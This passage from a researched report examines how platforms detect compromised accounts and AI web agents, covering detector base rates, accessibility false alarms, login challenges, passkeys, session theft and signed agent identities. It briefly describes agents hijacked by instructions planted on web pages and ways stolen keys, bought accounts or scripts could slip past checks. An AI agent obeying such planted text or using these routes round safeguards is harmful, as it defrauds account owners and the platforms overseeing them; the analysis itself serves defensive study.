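share of alerts that are right = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)).

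These are the counts for a million sessions:

| | If 1% are in compromised accounts | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in compromised accounts | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 9,500 | 950 |
| Missed | 500 | 50 |
| Other sessions | 990,000 | 999,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Total alerts | 19,400 | 10,940 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 49% | 9% |

When compromised accounts are ten times rarer, the detector raises a tenth as many correct alerts but almost the same number of false alarms. Nobody has published the true proportion for agent sessions, so a platform can't assume that the better column applies to it. At 0.1%, the detector would have to limit false alarms to about one in 1,050 ordinary sessions for half of its alerts to be right.

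*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem in a different setting, where an attacker plants text that misleads someone's agent. It counts alerts per 1,000 sessions, a helpful measure because someone has to read each alert. The 0.1% example would produce about 11 alerts per 1,000 sessions. At five minutes per alert, reviewing those from a million sessions would take more than 900 hours, nearly all of it spent on innocent customers.

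The experiments are too small to show that any detector has a low enough false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their visits for testing, which would be about 109 of the human ones, and their best classifier made no mistakes. But if its true false alarm rate were 2.7%, the chance of seeing no mistakes would still be

(1 − 0.027)^109 ≈ 0.05.

So the perfect score is compatible with a false alarm rate well above the 1% in the example. The calculation also understates the uncertainty, because each student made several visits and one person's visits tend to be similar. As in the bank survey, showing with similar confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent visits without an error.

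Using an agent detector to find compromised accounts would produce many false alarms, because many customers use agents themselves. If 20,000 sessions in a million came from agents acting with permission and 200 from agents in compromised accounts, a flawless agent detector would flag all 20,200, and only about 1% of its alerts would lead to a compromised account.

A second check can help a lot. If another test with the same error rates is applied to the 10,940 alerts from the 0.1% example, and the two tests make unrelated mistakes, about 903 correct alerts and 100 false ones remain, so 90% are right. The second test would miss 47 of the compromised sessions that the first had caught, which may be acceptable. But in practice the mistakes are often related. A customer flagged as unusual by one detector may also be flagged by the next, and for some people this happens on every visit.

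### Who gets the false alarms

If a site mistakes customers for agents and texts them a code, most will manage, and the delay may be only ten seconds. If it deletes their reviews without explanation or locks them out of their accounts, they may have to persuade the company that they are human, possibly by writing to another automated system. A platform with an uncertain detector should therefore start with responses that it can easily reverse.

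If every session had the same 1% chance of a false alarm, someone who visited a site 200 times a year would have an 87% chance of at least one. In practice, though, false alarms will probably be concentrated among people whose equipment or behaviour differs from the detector's training examples.

A detector trained on the behavior of people using a mouse could mistake people who rely on assistive software for automation. A blind person using a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, usually navigates with the keyboard and may hardly move the pointer. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. Someone with limited hand movement may use a single switch and leave long, regular pauses between actions.

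How often this happens is unknown. Everyone in Choudhary and colleagues' human data used a mouse, so the study doesn't cover people who use only a keyboard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample of internet users, and don't report results for anyone using assistive software.

A low overall false alarm rate can also hide a high rate among people who use assistive software. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 of a million genuine sessions come from these people, and that a detector wrongly flags 3,000 of those sessions and 7,000 of the other 990,000. Its overall false alarm rate is 1%, but the rate is 30% for people using assistive software and about 0.7% for everyone else. A platform could find its own figures by asking people who use screen readers, dictation or switches to test the detector, and then reporting their false alarm rate separately.

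The choice of response matters even more for this group. A site that answers suspicious visits with a picture puzzle may flag a blind customer because she uses a screen reader, then give her a test she can't see. Adding more puzzles would make this worse, and Fayolle and colleagues warn that stacking CAPTCHAs can make a site much harder for legitimate visitors to use.

A web agent can be assistive software. Someone who can't use a shop's review form might dictate her review of a kettle and ask an agent to post it. A good detector would identify the agent, and a site that blocked every agent would shut her out.

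## How platforms detect that an account has changed hands

A platform can detect that an account has a new user by comparing the account's current activity with its past activity, without knowing whether the new user is an agent. If a customer in Leeds has bought gardening tools from the same laptop for six years, a login from another country followed by a five-star kettle review is odd, whether a person or an agent wrote it. This approach is also fairer to people who use agents as assistive software, because an agent that has always posted a customer's reviews is part of her normal pattern.

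### What a platform compares

The comparison starts at login. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) describes sites that sort login attempts into good, suspicious and bad, using the network address, location, browser set-up and the account's usual pattern of use. The sites seldom disclose how they do this, so outsiders can't easily test their methods.

After login, the platform can watch what the account does. *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), a report to the British communications regulator Ofcom, lists changes that people who had worked against fraud at large platforms look for. These include a new email address or payment card, a jump in advertising spending, a different language and posts on unrelated subjects. The anti-fraud workers stressed that one signal is never enough, because honest people move house, change cards and share a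 business account with relatives.

An account's genuine history helps an intruder get past classifiers that look for spam from new accounts. One interviewee described a local politician who got approval to run political adverts, stopped using the account after the campaign and never deleted it. Fraudsters can easily take over such an account. But its history also gives the platform a record of the owner's usual behaviour to compare with the intruder's, which a new account doesn't have.

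Detection also depends on whether anyone still uses the account, because an active owner may find a review she didn't write, or get a login alert, and complain. Alerts are an imperfect safeguard. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), which examined 72 real login notifications, warns that they can overwhelm people by asking them to make a decision based on technical jargon.

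The owner of a dormant account may no longer read the mailbox that receives the alert. The platform can see that the account is active again, but it has no recent habits to compare, and a real owner returning after two years with a new phone and a new address would look much like an intruder. An account built for sale has no victim, and its record shows the habits of the seller or the seller's software.

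### Messages that are out of character

In *COMPA*, Egele, Stringhini and colleagues (2013) built a system that learned how each Twitter user normally posted. It recorded the hour, the app, the language, the topic, the websites the user linked to and the people they addressed. On Facebook it could also use how often they wrote to people in their own local network. The system scored each new message on every feature, from 0 for normal to 1 for highly unusual. When it combined the scores on Twitter, it gave the app the most weight, at 3.3, compared with 0.58 for language and 0.39 for topic.

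One odd message did not set off an alarm. The system also looked for similar messages from other accounts in the same hour and checked how many of them were out of character for their senders. In a group of n messages, that share had to exceed

max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n).

If enough messages in a group were out of character, the system treated every sender in the group as compromised, including those whose own message looked normal. The threshold was 8 messages in a group of 10, but only 33 in a group of 100.

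The researchers ran the system on more than 1.4 billion tweets between May and August 2011. When it grouped messages by their wording, it flagged 343,229 accounts, 3.6% of which the researchers could not confirm as compromised. Because that figure is a share of flagged accounts, it already reflects how rare compromised accounts are, unlike the 1% false alarm rate in the earlier base-rate example. Three months later, only 24% of the suspicious messages were still online, compared with 82% of messages from groups the system had classified as harmless. More than 96% of the flagged accounts still existed, as one would expect if their owners were real people who had cleaned up after an intruder.

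Much of this accuracy came from raising an alarm only for a group of out-of-character messages, not for a single one. When the researchers looked at 64,368 randomly chosen users, about 4% had most recently posted something out of character. After setting aside messages from well-known apps, they inspected the remaining 2,191 and found nothing malicious. On a site with a million messages a day, flagging every out-of-character message would raise about 40,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false.

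The system raised false alarms less often as an account's history grew longer, and it did not profile accounts with fewer than ten messages. This is direct evidence that a long history helps the platform as well as the intruder.

The kettle maker would still be hard to catch this way. If he posts one review from one bought account, there is no group to find, a limit that Egele and colleagues acknowledge. If he uses fifty accounts, a script might repeat the same wording, but an agent can word each review differently. In 2015 the same team extended the approach to single high-profile accounts in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*. Those accounts belong to media companies and businesses that post constantly, whereas a shopper who writes three reviews a year leaves very little history to compare with a new review.

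More recent work measures change itself. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, turned each Twitter account's history into a string of symbols for posts, replies, reposts and pauses. They cut the string into segments and measured how much the segments differed. One of their measures relies on file compression. If x and y are two segments and C is the size of a compressed file, then

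difference = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose each segment compresses to 100 bytes. If the two compress to 120 bytes together, they share most of their patterns and the difference is 0.2. If they compress to 190 bytes together, the difference is 0.9.

Genuine users changed moderately over time, while bots changed either very little or a great deal. The large changes may have occurred because somebody had given the account a new purpose. The method's F1 score for detecting bots was 0.86, a little below the 0.92 of an established tool that uses more than 1,000 features. For influence campaigns, its average score was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the best of three rival methods. Ariyarathne and colleagues mention that an account that becomes very active after a long silence is suspicious, but they did not test the method on stolen accounts.

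*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) comes closer to testing for a change of user. It compares a gamer's style in their last five matches with their style in the 20 matches before. The test included ten accounts with a deliberate change in behaviour, and the method flagged eight. With so few accounts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The threshold also marked 15 of 100 accounts as suspicious, far too many to lock, so the paper sensibly presents the method as a way to choose accounts for closer inspection.

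Evidence of a handover can fade quickly in a design like this. After 25 matches by a new player, both windows contain only that person's play, and the account looks consistent again. A platform can prevent this by keeping an older record for comparison, but then it has to store data about its customers' habits for longer.

None of these studies put a web agent in control of an account, so their accuracy against one is unknown.

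### Asking for proof at login

When a login looks suspicious, the platform can ask the user to prove that they own the account. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied 14 kinds of challenge at Google, using data from 2017 and 2018. They examined 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers, 453 to attackers who had picked a particular victim, and 1.2 million to people they believed were the real owners. For part of the sample of presumed owners, Google challenged random users on familiar devices and let them skip the test after five seconds.

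| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Owners on familiar devices who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 45% |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases | 22% |
| Give the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% | 64% |
| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | too few cases | 62% |

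The challenges that owners passed most often were also the ones phishers passed most often. A phishing page can, for example, ask the victim for her phone number. The owners' pass rates understate how well they could answer, because most of those who failed had skipped the challenge or given up. Among owners who responded to the phone prompt, 93% answered correctly.

The bot column is probably the most out of date. Some of those bots may only have been checking whether a password worked, and none was a web agent that could look for a code in an inbox it also controlled. Even in 2018, 8% of phishers who faced the backup email challenge passed it.

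Overall, Google blocked more than 99.99% of takeover attempts by bots and 92% of attacks that began with phishing. The 8% of phishing attacks that got through were serious because, at the time, Google did not challenge a phisher again after a successful login, and the phisher's device became part of the account's history.

### Passkeys and stolen sessions

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the private key stays on the owner's device or in a password manager that syncs it across devices. At login the site sends a random number. The owner approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, the device signs the number with the private key, and the site checks the signature. Credential stuffing fails because there is no password to reuse. Ordinary phishing fails too, because the passkey doesn't work on a copy of the site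 at a different address.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates in *The State of Passkeys 2026* that 5 billion are in use. In its April survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. Company records in the *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* show lower adoption. At the participating companies, 93% of accounts could have a passkey, but only 36% had one, and passkeys accounted for 26% of sign-ins. These companies adopted passkeys early, so the figures at a typical shop are probably lower. Even if an account has a passkey, a thief with the old password can still get in if the site accepts it.

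Passkeys protect only the login. A thief who presents a stolen session token is already signed in, so the site asks for neither a passkey nor a code. Okta, which sells login software, examined data from 5,871 infected machines that criminals had released for free on August 2, 2026. It found 9,829 Google session tokens, 9,213 of them unexpired, and 349 from Amazon's shopping and cloud services, 254 of them unexpired. An unexpired token may still fail if the owner or the company has cancelled the session, so the unexpired counts are an upper limit on how many a thief could have used.

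*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes Google's web standard for limiting the use of stolen cookies. At login, a security chip in the computer creates a pair of keys and never releases the private one. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove that it has access to the private key before it gets a new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another machine can use it only until it expires. Malware that stays on the owner's computer may still be able to act through the owner's browser.

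Chrome began supporting the standard for the general public on Windows in April 2026. Google turned it on by default for its own accounts there in May (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*) and extended the protection to Macs in August (Belfiore, 2026, *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*). Other websites have to add support themselves. The web security service Report URI has offered it at every login since September 1, which Helme (2026) believes was one of the first deployments outside Google (*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Most shops and forums therefore probably still use cookies that work on any machine. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft where the protection applies, but give no figure.

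Step-up verification limits the damage from a stolen token. If the site asks for a passkey or code before a payment, a new delivery address or a change of email, a thief who has only the token can view the account but can't lock the owner out. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes a more gradual version, in which a session's permissions depend on how much doubt remains about the user, how critical the action is and how much a restriction would reduce usefulness. A shop could let a doubtful session read old orders but hold back its reviews until the owner confirmed the login. This would protect shoppers from reviews posted from stolen accounts, which payment checks don't stop.

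### When the owner helps

These defences assume that the owner wants to keep other people out, which isn't true of someone who sells her account or asks an agent to act for her.

| Defence | Thief with a password | Thief with a session token | Buyer whose seller cooperates | Agent on the owner's own device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Stopped, if the site no longer accepts the password | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped once the owner has signed in |
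| Device-bound session | Not stopped | Stopped when the cookie expires | Not stopped, because a new login creates a new session | Not stopped |
| Step-up verification | Stopped at protected actions | Stopped at protected actions | Not stopped | Paused, if only the owner can pass the check |
| Comparison with the past | Sometimes noticed | Sometimes noticed | Sometimes noticed, but nobody complains | Seldom noticed unless behaviour changes |

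Passkeys, bound sessions and step-up checks all test for something the rightful owner has, and a willing seller can use it on the buyer's behalf. These checks may still slow the trade, because a seller who has to respond whenever the platform asks for new proof can't easily hand over a thousand accounts and disappear. To detect a single careful sale, the platform has to rely on the account's behaviour, and YouTube's record with repurposed channels suggests that a platform may not act even on an obvious change.

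An agent in the account owner's browser also has her bound session. The platform is right to let the agent in if she directed it to act, but the session is just as valid if the agent has misunderstood her or is following instructions that someone planted on a web page. A step-up check that requires her fingerprint at least lets her decide whether to proceed. A code sent to her email may not, because the agent might be able to read her inbox.

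### What the checks cost owners

Doerfler and colleagues found that only 47.8% of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, but 97.3% of users got into their accounts within a week. For users who needed only a password, the figures were 89.5% and 95.8%. So the challenges delayed many owners without clearly locking more of them out permanently. Some of the failed logins were probably hijackers, so genuine owners probably did better than the figures for challenged logins suggest.

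People who had forgotten their passwords did less well. After a week, 6.2% of users in account recovery still had not regained access to their accounts, though some may not have tried again. Only 22% passed when Google asked a security question during recovery, and 7% when it asked for a printed backup code.

A platform can't fix this just by making recovery easier, because an intruder can ask for recovery too. Gurley and Allen's interviewees thought the best outcome of a takeover was returning the account to its owner, but this was also one of the most laborious, since staff must avoid handing it to the fraudster. Meanwhile, the platform may restrict what the account can do. If staff can't establish who owns it, they may delete it permanently, and the victim loses years of messages or purchases.

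According to *SoK* (2024), a review of login methods for services with end-to-end encryption, providers of these services can't restore access for users who have lost their credentials, and some users don't realise this.

Stronger protection can also make login easier. The FIDO Alliance reports that 93% of sign-ins with passkeys succeed, compared with 63% for other methods, and that help-desk incidents about logins fell by 81%. The group has an interest in good results, and its data come from companies that chose to adopt passkeys early, but the gap is large. The difficulty comes instead when someone loses every device that holds the passkey and has to prove their identity another way.

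The defences also differ in how much they reveal about the owner. To detect unusual activity, a platform needs a record of when the owner is awake, where she goes, whom she writes to and in which language. A burglar or an abusive partner could exploit that record if it leaked. Device-bound sessions need far less data, because the browser creates a separate key for each session and websites can't use the keys to track a person across sites. This makes them the better choice against stolen tokens, but they can't replace the behavioural record when an owner has sold her account.

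Checks cost platforms money too, which helps explain why they hesitate to use them. Gurley and Allen's interviewees put the cost of a text-message code at about half a cent and an identity check at about a dollar. Checking a million users once would cost roughly $5,000 by text message or $1 million with identity documents. Document checks would also lose the platform customers who are unwilling to show a passport to a shop.

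## Whether signed agent identities could hold up

A platform could avoid some of these checks if agents identified themselves reliably. It would not have to infer from pauses or browser updates that a visitor was an agent, and it could ask people for documents less often. Agents could identify themselves by signing their requests, since a signature is much harder to fake than a name.

### How a site checks a signature

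The main proposal is Web Bot Auth, which engineers are developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current version. If the company behind the kettle maker's agent adopted it, a visit to the shop would go like this:

1. The company creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
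2. Each time the agent requests a page or submits a form, its software signs the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the shop's domain name or the full address of the page, plus the times when the signature was created and will expire. The request also states where to find the public key.
3. The shop fetches the public key, checks the signature against it, and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.
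4. The shop applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, limit how many requests it can make, or turn it away.

A program that copies the agent's name can't produce a matching signature without the private key. If the shop can't fetch the public key, Meunier and Major advise it to treat the signature as unverified rather than false, because the company's server may be down.

If a signature covers only the shop's domain name, it remains valid for any page and any content on that site until it expires, so someone who copied it could attach it to a different review. To prevent this, the agent can also sign the page address and a digest (a short code computed from the content), but the draft doesn't require either. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare suggests roughly a minute because it doesn't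 check whether a signature has been used before. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, and his colleague Jonathan Hoyland worried that signatures alone might be too weak, and proposed tying each one to the encrypted connection that carries it so that a copy would fail on any other connection.

### What a missing signature can't prove

A signed request shows that someone with the private key signed it and that a particular web address publishes the matching public key. This identifies the agent's operator only if the site knows who controls that address. Google's agent, for example, signs as agent.bot.goog, so a shop that knows the domain belongs to Google can conclude that Google operates the agent. If the shop doesn't recognize the domain, it can tell only that the same party has come back.

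An unsigned visit proves nothing about who sent it. People don't sign their requests, but most agents don't either. If a site has h visits from people and a visits from agents, and a share s of the agents' visits carry signatures, then

share of unsigned visits that come from people = h / (h + a(1 − s)).

Suppose a site gets 950,000 visits from people and 50,000 from agents. If no agent signs, 95% of unsigned visits come from people. In Arkose's data, about 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions had a verified identity. If that share of the site's agent visits are signed, the proportion of unsigned visits that come from people rises only to 95.1%. If 90% are signed, it rises to 99.5%, but 5,000 agent visits remain unsigned. Those would probably include most of the agents whose operators want to conceal them, because anyone can leave a signature off.

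The founding charter of the standard's working group, published in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), excludes techniques for distinguishing bots that don't participate from other visitors. It also excludes authenticating the person behind an agent, which a shop would need to do to detect a compromised account.

### Adoption by late 2026

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and the IETF set up the working group that October. The group planned to send its main specification for approval in April 2026, but it did not adopt the draft until 1 September, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). At that point Meunier and Major's draft had not gone to the steering group that approves standards, and it will expire in March 2027 unless they update it.

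Companies started using signatures long before that. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Cloudflare checks them across its network and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service. A shop can therefore tell that a request comes from Amazon's service but not which customer is running the agent, though Amazon plans to give customers separate keys. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Rijo also reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it, but that few carried a signature by the end of the month.

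Most of the large companies therefore have the technology, but sites still can't expect a signature from an honest agent.

### Tokens that record permission

A shop may recognise an agent and still not know whether the account holder sent it. Authenticated delegation would add a token, a signed digital record that names the person, the agent and the actions the person permits. Suppose a customer wants her agent to review a kettle. She signs in to the shop and approves a token that lets the agent post one review by Friday. The agent presents the token with its own signature, and the shop checks that the signature belongs to the agent named in the token and that the token covers the action. If the agent tries to change her delivery address, the shop refuses.

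Web Bot Auth provides no such token. Meunier and Major leave delegation for a separate specification. They warn that even if an agent and the remote browser it uses both sign a request, the signatures don't show that the agent authorised the browser.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose several of the missing parts in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Identity binding verifies a person or company, then links that identity to a particular agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. Certification would let others check claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. A shop dealing with the agent wouldn't need to see the customer's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it in case of legal action, or the shop could learn only that a real person is responsible.

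Sites and agent companies would have to agree on a format for these tokens. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the problem to standards bodies. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that Cloudflare didn't name the coalition's members. Cloudflare already offers its customers a more limited tool, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. A hash is a code that is computed from other data and is hard to reverse, so the site can presumably recognise a returning user without learning her name.

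This could also help shops detect compromised accounts. If the code stays the same from visit to visit, a shop could notice when an account that had always used one person's agent switched to another person's. This is only an inference from what the code appears to do, and the check would not work the first time a customer used an agent, because the shop would have no earlier code to compare.

### A separate entrance for agents

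Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic to an existing service (their example is Airbnb) from its other traffic. A shop with such a channel could let agents read past orders and draft reviews, but publish a review only after the customer confirmed it. The shop could also close the channel during an attack while people kept shopping.

Parts of a system for signed agent identities already exist. Xu and Li list services, including Shopify, PayPal and GitHub, that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside software. Ordinary programs can use the same connections, so using one doesn't by itself show that an AI model is involved.

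Agents don't have to use a site's separate channel for agents. If that channel doesn't allow reviews, a kettle maker can have his agent post them through the pages meant for people. The channel therefore has to be more useful to honest agents than those pages are, or the site has to detect agents that don't use it. Web Bot Auth is for agents that visit the ordinary pages, since the IETF group excluded interfaces that serve only software.

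### Proof-of-Agentness

Xu and Li's Proof-of-Agentness, from October 2026, reverses the purpose of a CAPTCHA. It is meant to admit agents and keep out scripts, which can flood a site with far fewer resources. The site checks for evidence that a language model took part, without identifying whose model it was.

In one version, the site sets a reading test. Its software inserts randomly chosen names and values into a prepared story of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then shows the visitor only the story and a question about it. Because the software chose the facts, it can calculate the correct answer without using a model.

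Eight models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%. Individual models scored between 85% and 100%, and each challenge used an average of 1,647 tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. That gap is large, but 21% is too high if a script can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be

1 − (1 − 0.21)^10 ≈ 0.91.

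A site would have to limit attempts or, as Xu and Li suggest, discard questions that simple programs can answer. It would also have to keep the stories secret and replace them from time to time.

Xu and Li point out that a visitor could use a model to pass the test and a script for everything after it. If one pass allowed a hundred submissions, the visitor would use an average of about 16 model tokens per submission. More frequent tests would raise that number, but they would also make honest agents use more tokens.

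The other version monitors how visitors behave. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, several scripts and several agents. Four of the classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they had not seen in training, and every mistake confused a script with an agent. But only 24 of the visits in that test came from people, all from four participants. A classifier that misjudged 12% of human visits would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

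### Four tests of the designs

The table compares how the designs would handle an honest agent, an agent that doesn't sign, a thief with a stolen signing key, and a legitimate agent working in a compromised account.

| Design | Honest agent | Agent that doesn't sign | Stolen signing key | Legitimate agent in a compromised account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request signing | Site recognises it | Site learns nothing | Thief can pose as the agent until sites drop the key | Not stopped |
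| Delegation token | Site sees what it may do | Stopped only where the site requires a token | Thief also needs a token | Stopped if approval requires proof the thief lacks |
| Agent channel | Gets suitable access and limits | Can use the pages meant for people | Depends on how the channel identifies agents | Limited to what the channel allows |
| Proof-of-Agentness | Usually passes | Can pass | Makes no difference to the reading test | Can pass |

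Request signing works best for honest agents. The telecom carrier's customers used an agent that looked like an ordinary browser. If the agent had signed its requests, the carrier would not have needed to study a browser update, and the site's staff could have recognised the agent on the first day and set limits for it.

A stolen key is more serious. The company can remove the public key from its website, but Meunier and Major's draft gives it no way to tell sites immediately that the key is no longer valid. Each site keeps accepting the key until its saved copy expires. One example in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the company removed it. Meunier and Major say that shorter signature lifetimes are the only faster remedy. That works against someone who has copied a signature, but a thief with the private key can make new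 ones.

The damage also depends on how many agents share the key. If one key covers a whole service, a thief can pose as any agent on it, and sites that block the key will block all the service's honest customers. Google's advice to keep checking network addresses would help, because the thief would also have to send requests from the service's machines. A delegation token also gives some protection, because a stolen agent key doesn't include any customer's permission. But a thief who also stole the key that signs the tokens could forge anyone's permission.

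Proof-of-Agentness has no signing key to steal, but Xu and Li also propose a combined score that gives 100 out of 100 to any visitor that passes the reading test or presents a verified identity, so a script with a stolen key would score 100 without using a model.

A request from a compromised account can be fraudulent even when everything its signature proves is true. Suppose a thief has a shopper's password and tells a well-known agent to post a kettle review from the shopper's account. The agent is genuine, its company signs the request, and the shop correctly verifies the signature. Signing could even make the fraud easier if the shop exempts signed agents from its behavioural checks, because the thief then benefits from the agent company's reputation as well as the shopper's.

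A delegation token can stop a thief, depending on how the shop issues it. If a password is enough to approve an agent, he can approve his own. If approval requires the owner's passkey, a stolen password or session token won't be enough. Tokens do much less to prevent the misuse of bought accounts, because a willing seller could still approve the buyer's agent. They also give the owner of a stolen account a new thing to check, which is whether the thief's agent still has permission to use it. If the shop doesn't cancel old permissions when she recovers her account, that agent might continue to use it after she changes her password.

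The card networks' schemes add little to these tests. Rijo reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. A bank can refuse or reverse a suspicious card payment, but posting a false review doesn't involve a card payment.

### How signing could help against unsigned agents

Request signing could still make unsigned agents easier to deal with. If honest agents identify themselves, a site can be stricter with other automated visitors without turning away as many of its customers' assistants. According to slides presented at the IETF, agents are currently "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems associate automation with abuse.

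Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 agent visits in the same million are malicious and unsigned. A detector catches 95% of unsigned agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The site lets verified agents through.

| Share of honest agent visits with a signature | Malicious agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | People flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 47,025 | 9,500 | 0.8% |
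| 2.3% | 475 | 45,943 | 9,500 | 0.8% |
| 98% | 475 | 941 | 9,500 | 4% |

With 98% adoption, the site wrongly flags about one-fiftieth as many honest agents. At the current level of adoption, the number would hardly change. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them.

Signing doesn't help the 9,500 people in the table, who have no signature to offer, so a site can't simply demand one from every suspicious visitor. Meunier and Major's draft lets a site refuse a request and ask the visitor to sign it, but someone whose screen reader triggered the alert would need another way to continue. If the 500 malicious visits came through a popular signed agent, the site would let them all in.

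Agent companies also need a reason to sign. Most sites don't check, as DataDome's test with a false name showed, so an honest company would gain little there by proving its identity and might even lose access. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's controls probably blocked Manus because it had identified itself. An operator seeing that could reasonably decide not to identify its agent.

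Signatures also make it easier to charge agents or restrict them. In July 2025 Cloudflare added signatures to its programme for verified bots and, on the same day, began testing a system that charges crawlers for pages. By November 2026 its customers could block some agents on just the pages that carried advertising. A website may have good reason to do this, since an agent uses its servers without looking at the adverts. But if signing regularly leads to worse treatment, honest agents will stop signing, and sites will no longer be able to identify them by their signatures.

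Fair treatment would therefore mean giving an agent that signs at least as much access as a similar agent that doesn't, unless the signing agent's own behaviour gives the site a reason to restrict it. Sites could still refuse agents access. A bank, for example, could bar all agents from moving money, provided it was equally strict with those it caught without signatures.

There are also legitimate reasons not to sign. At an IETF (2025) meeting in Montreal, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group whose bot checks what prices a shop shows to anonymous shoppers. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. If a person runs an agent on her own laptop and signs with her own key, sites can recognise her wherever the agent goes. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals for this reason.

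### Who decides which agents to trust

Anyone with a website can publish a key, so the protocol itself doesn't require permission from a large company. But most shops won't investigate thousands of unfamiliar domains. They will probably rely on somebody else's list, and whoever keeps a popular list can decide which agents get through.

Cloudflare is in a strong position to run a scheme for signed agents because it protects so many sites. To qualify, an agent must follow Cloudflare's policy as well as sign its requests, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an undated blog post and a partisan source, accepts that signatures are useful but objects that developers have to apply to Cloudflare, meet a minimum volume of traffic, and may lose their place on its list if their traffic drops off. A volume requirement makes some sense for a company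 that has to maintain the list, but it works against new developers, who may need to be listed to get any traffic.

People at the Montreal meeting raised much the same objection. Gillmor thought that if bots and detectors kept competing anyway, Web Bot Auth would mainly create "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham warned that bots would become more centralised as the established ones built up reputations. Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was a good guide to behaviour at all. The chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

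Nottingham's point implies that signed identities could recreate the problem of aged accounts. An operator can abandon a web address with a bad record and start again at another, as Meunier and Major acknowledge, so sites have reason to distrust new addresses. An address with years of good behaviour then becomes valuable for the same reason as an old shopping account. Someone could buy the company that owns it, steal its signing key, or run honest agents from a new address until sites trusted it. No market in trusted addresses is known, but the incentive to acquire one would grow as more sites relied on signatures.

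*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that hides which agent is visiting. An organisation called an anchor first vets the agent's operator, for example by checking that it is a registered company or by charging $100. The agent can then prove to a site that the anchor approved it without revealing which of the anchor's customers it is. The site can still limit how many requests each agent makes, but it can't favour one approved agent over another or build a record of any of them. Without an individual record, an agent has less of a reputation for others to buy or steal. The working group gave the idea 40 minutes on its July agenda, as much as the signature draft got (IETF, 2026).

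The anchors could become gatekeepers. Rescorla and Barnes want agents to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors, and they suggest that a large network serving many websites could act as one. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, June 2026) reported that Google, Shopify and browser makers were supporting a related Cloudflare protocol called PACT. Broad support would make a system more useful to honest agents, but an agent that the main anchors rejected would be able to use fewer websites.

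Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity would also make abuse such as credential stuffing harder for sites to detect, because sites couldn't use the anonymous credentials to link several attempts to one sender. Sites would still have the sender's network address and the history of each account the sender tried to enter.

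## Whether registration and proof of personhood could hold up

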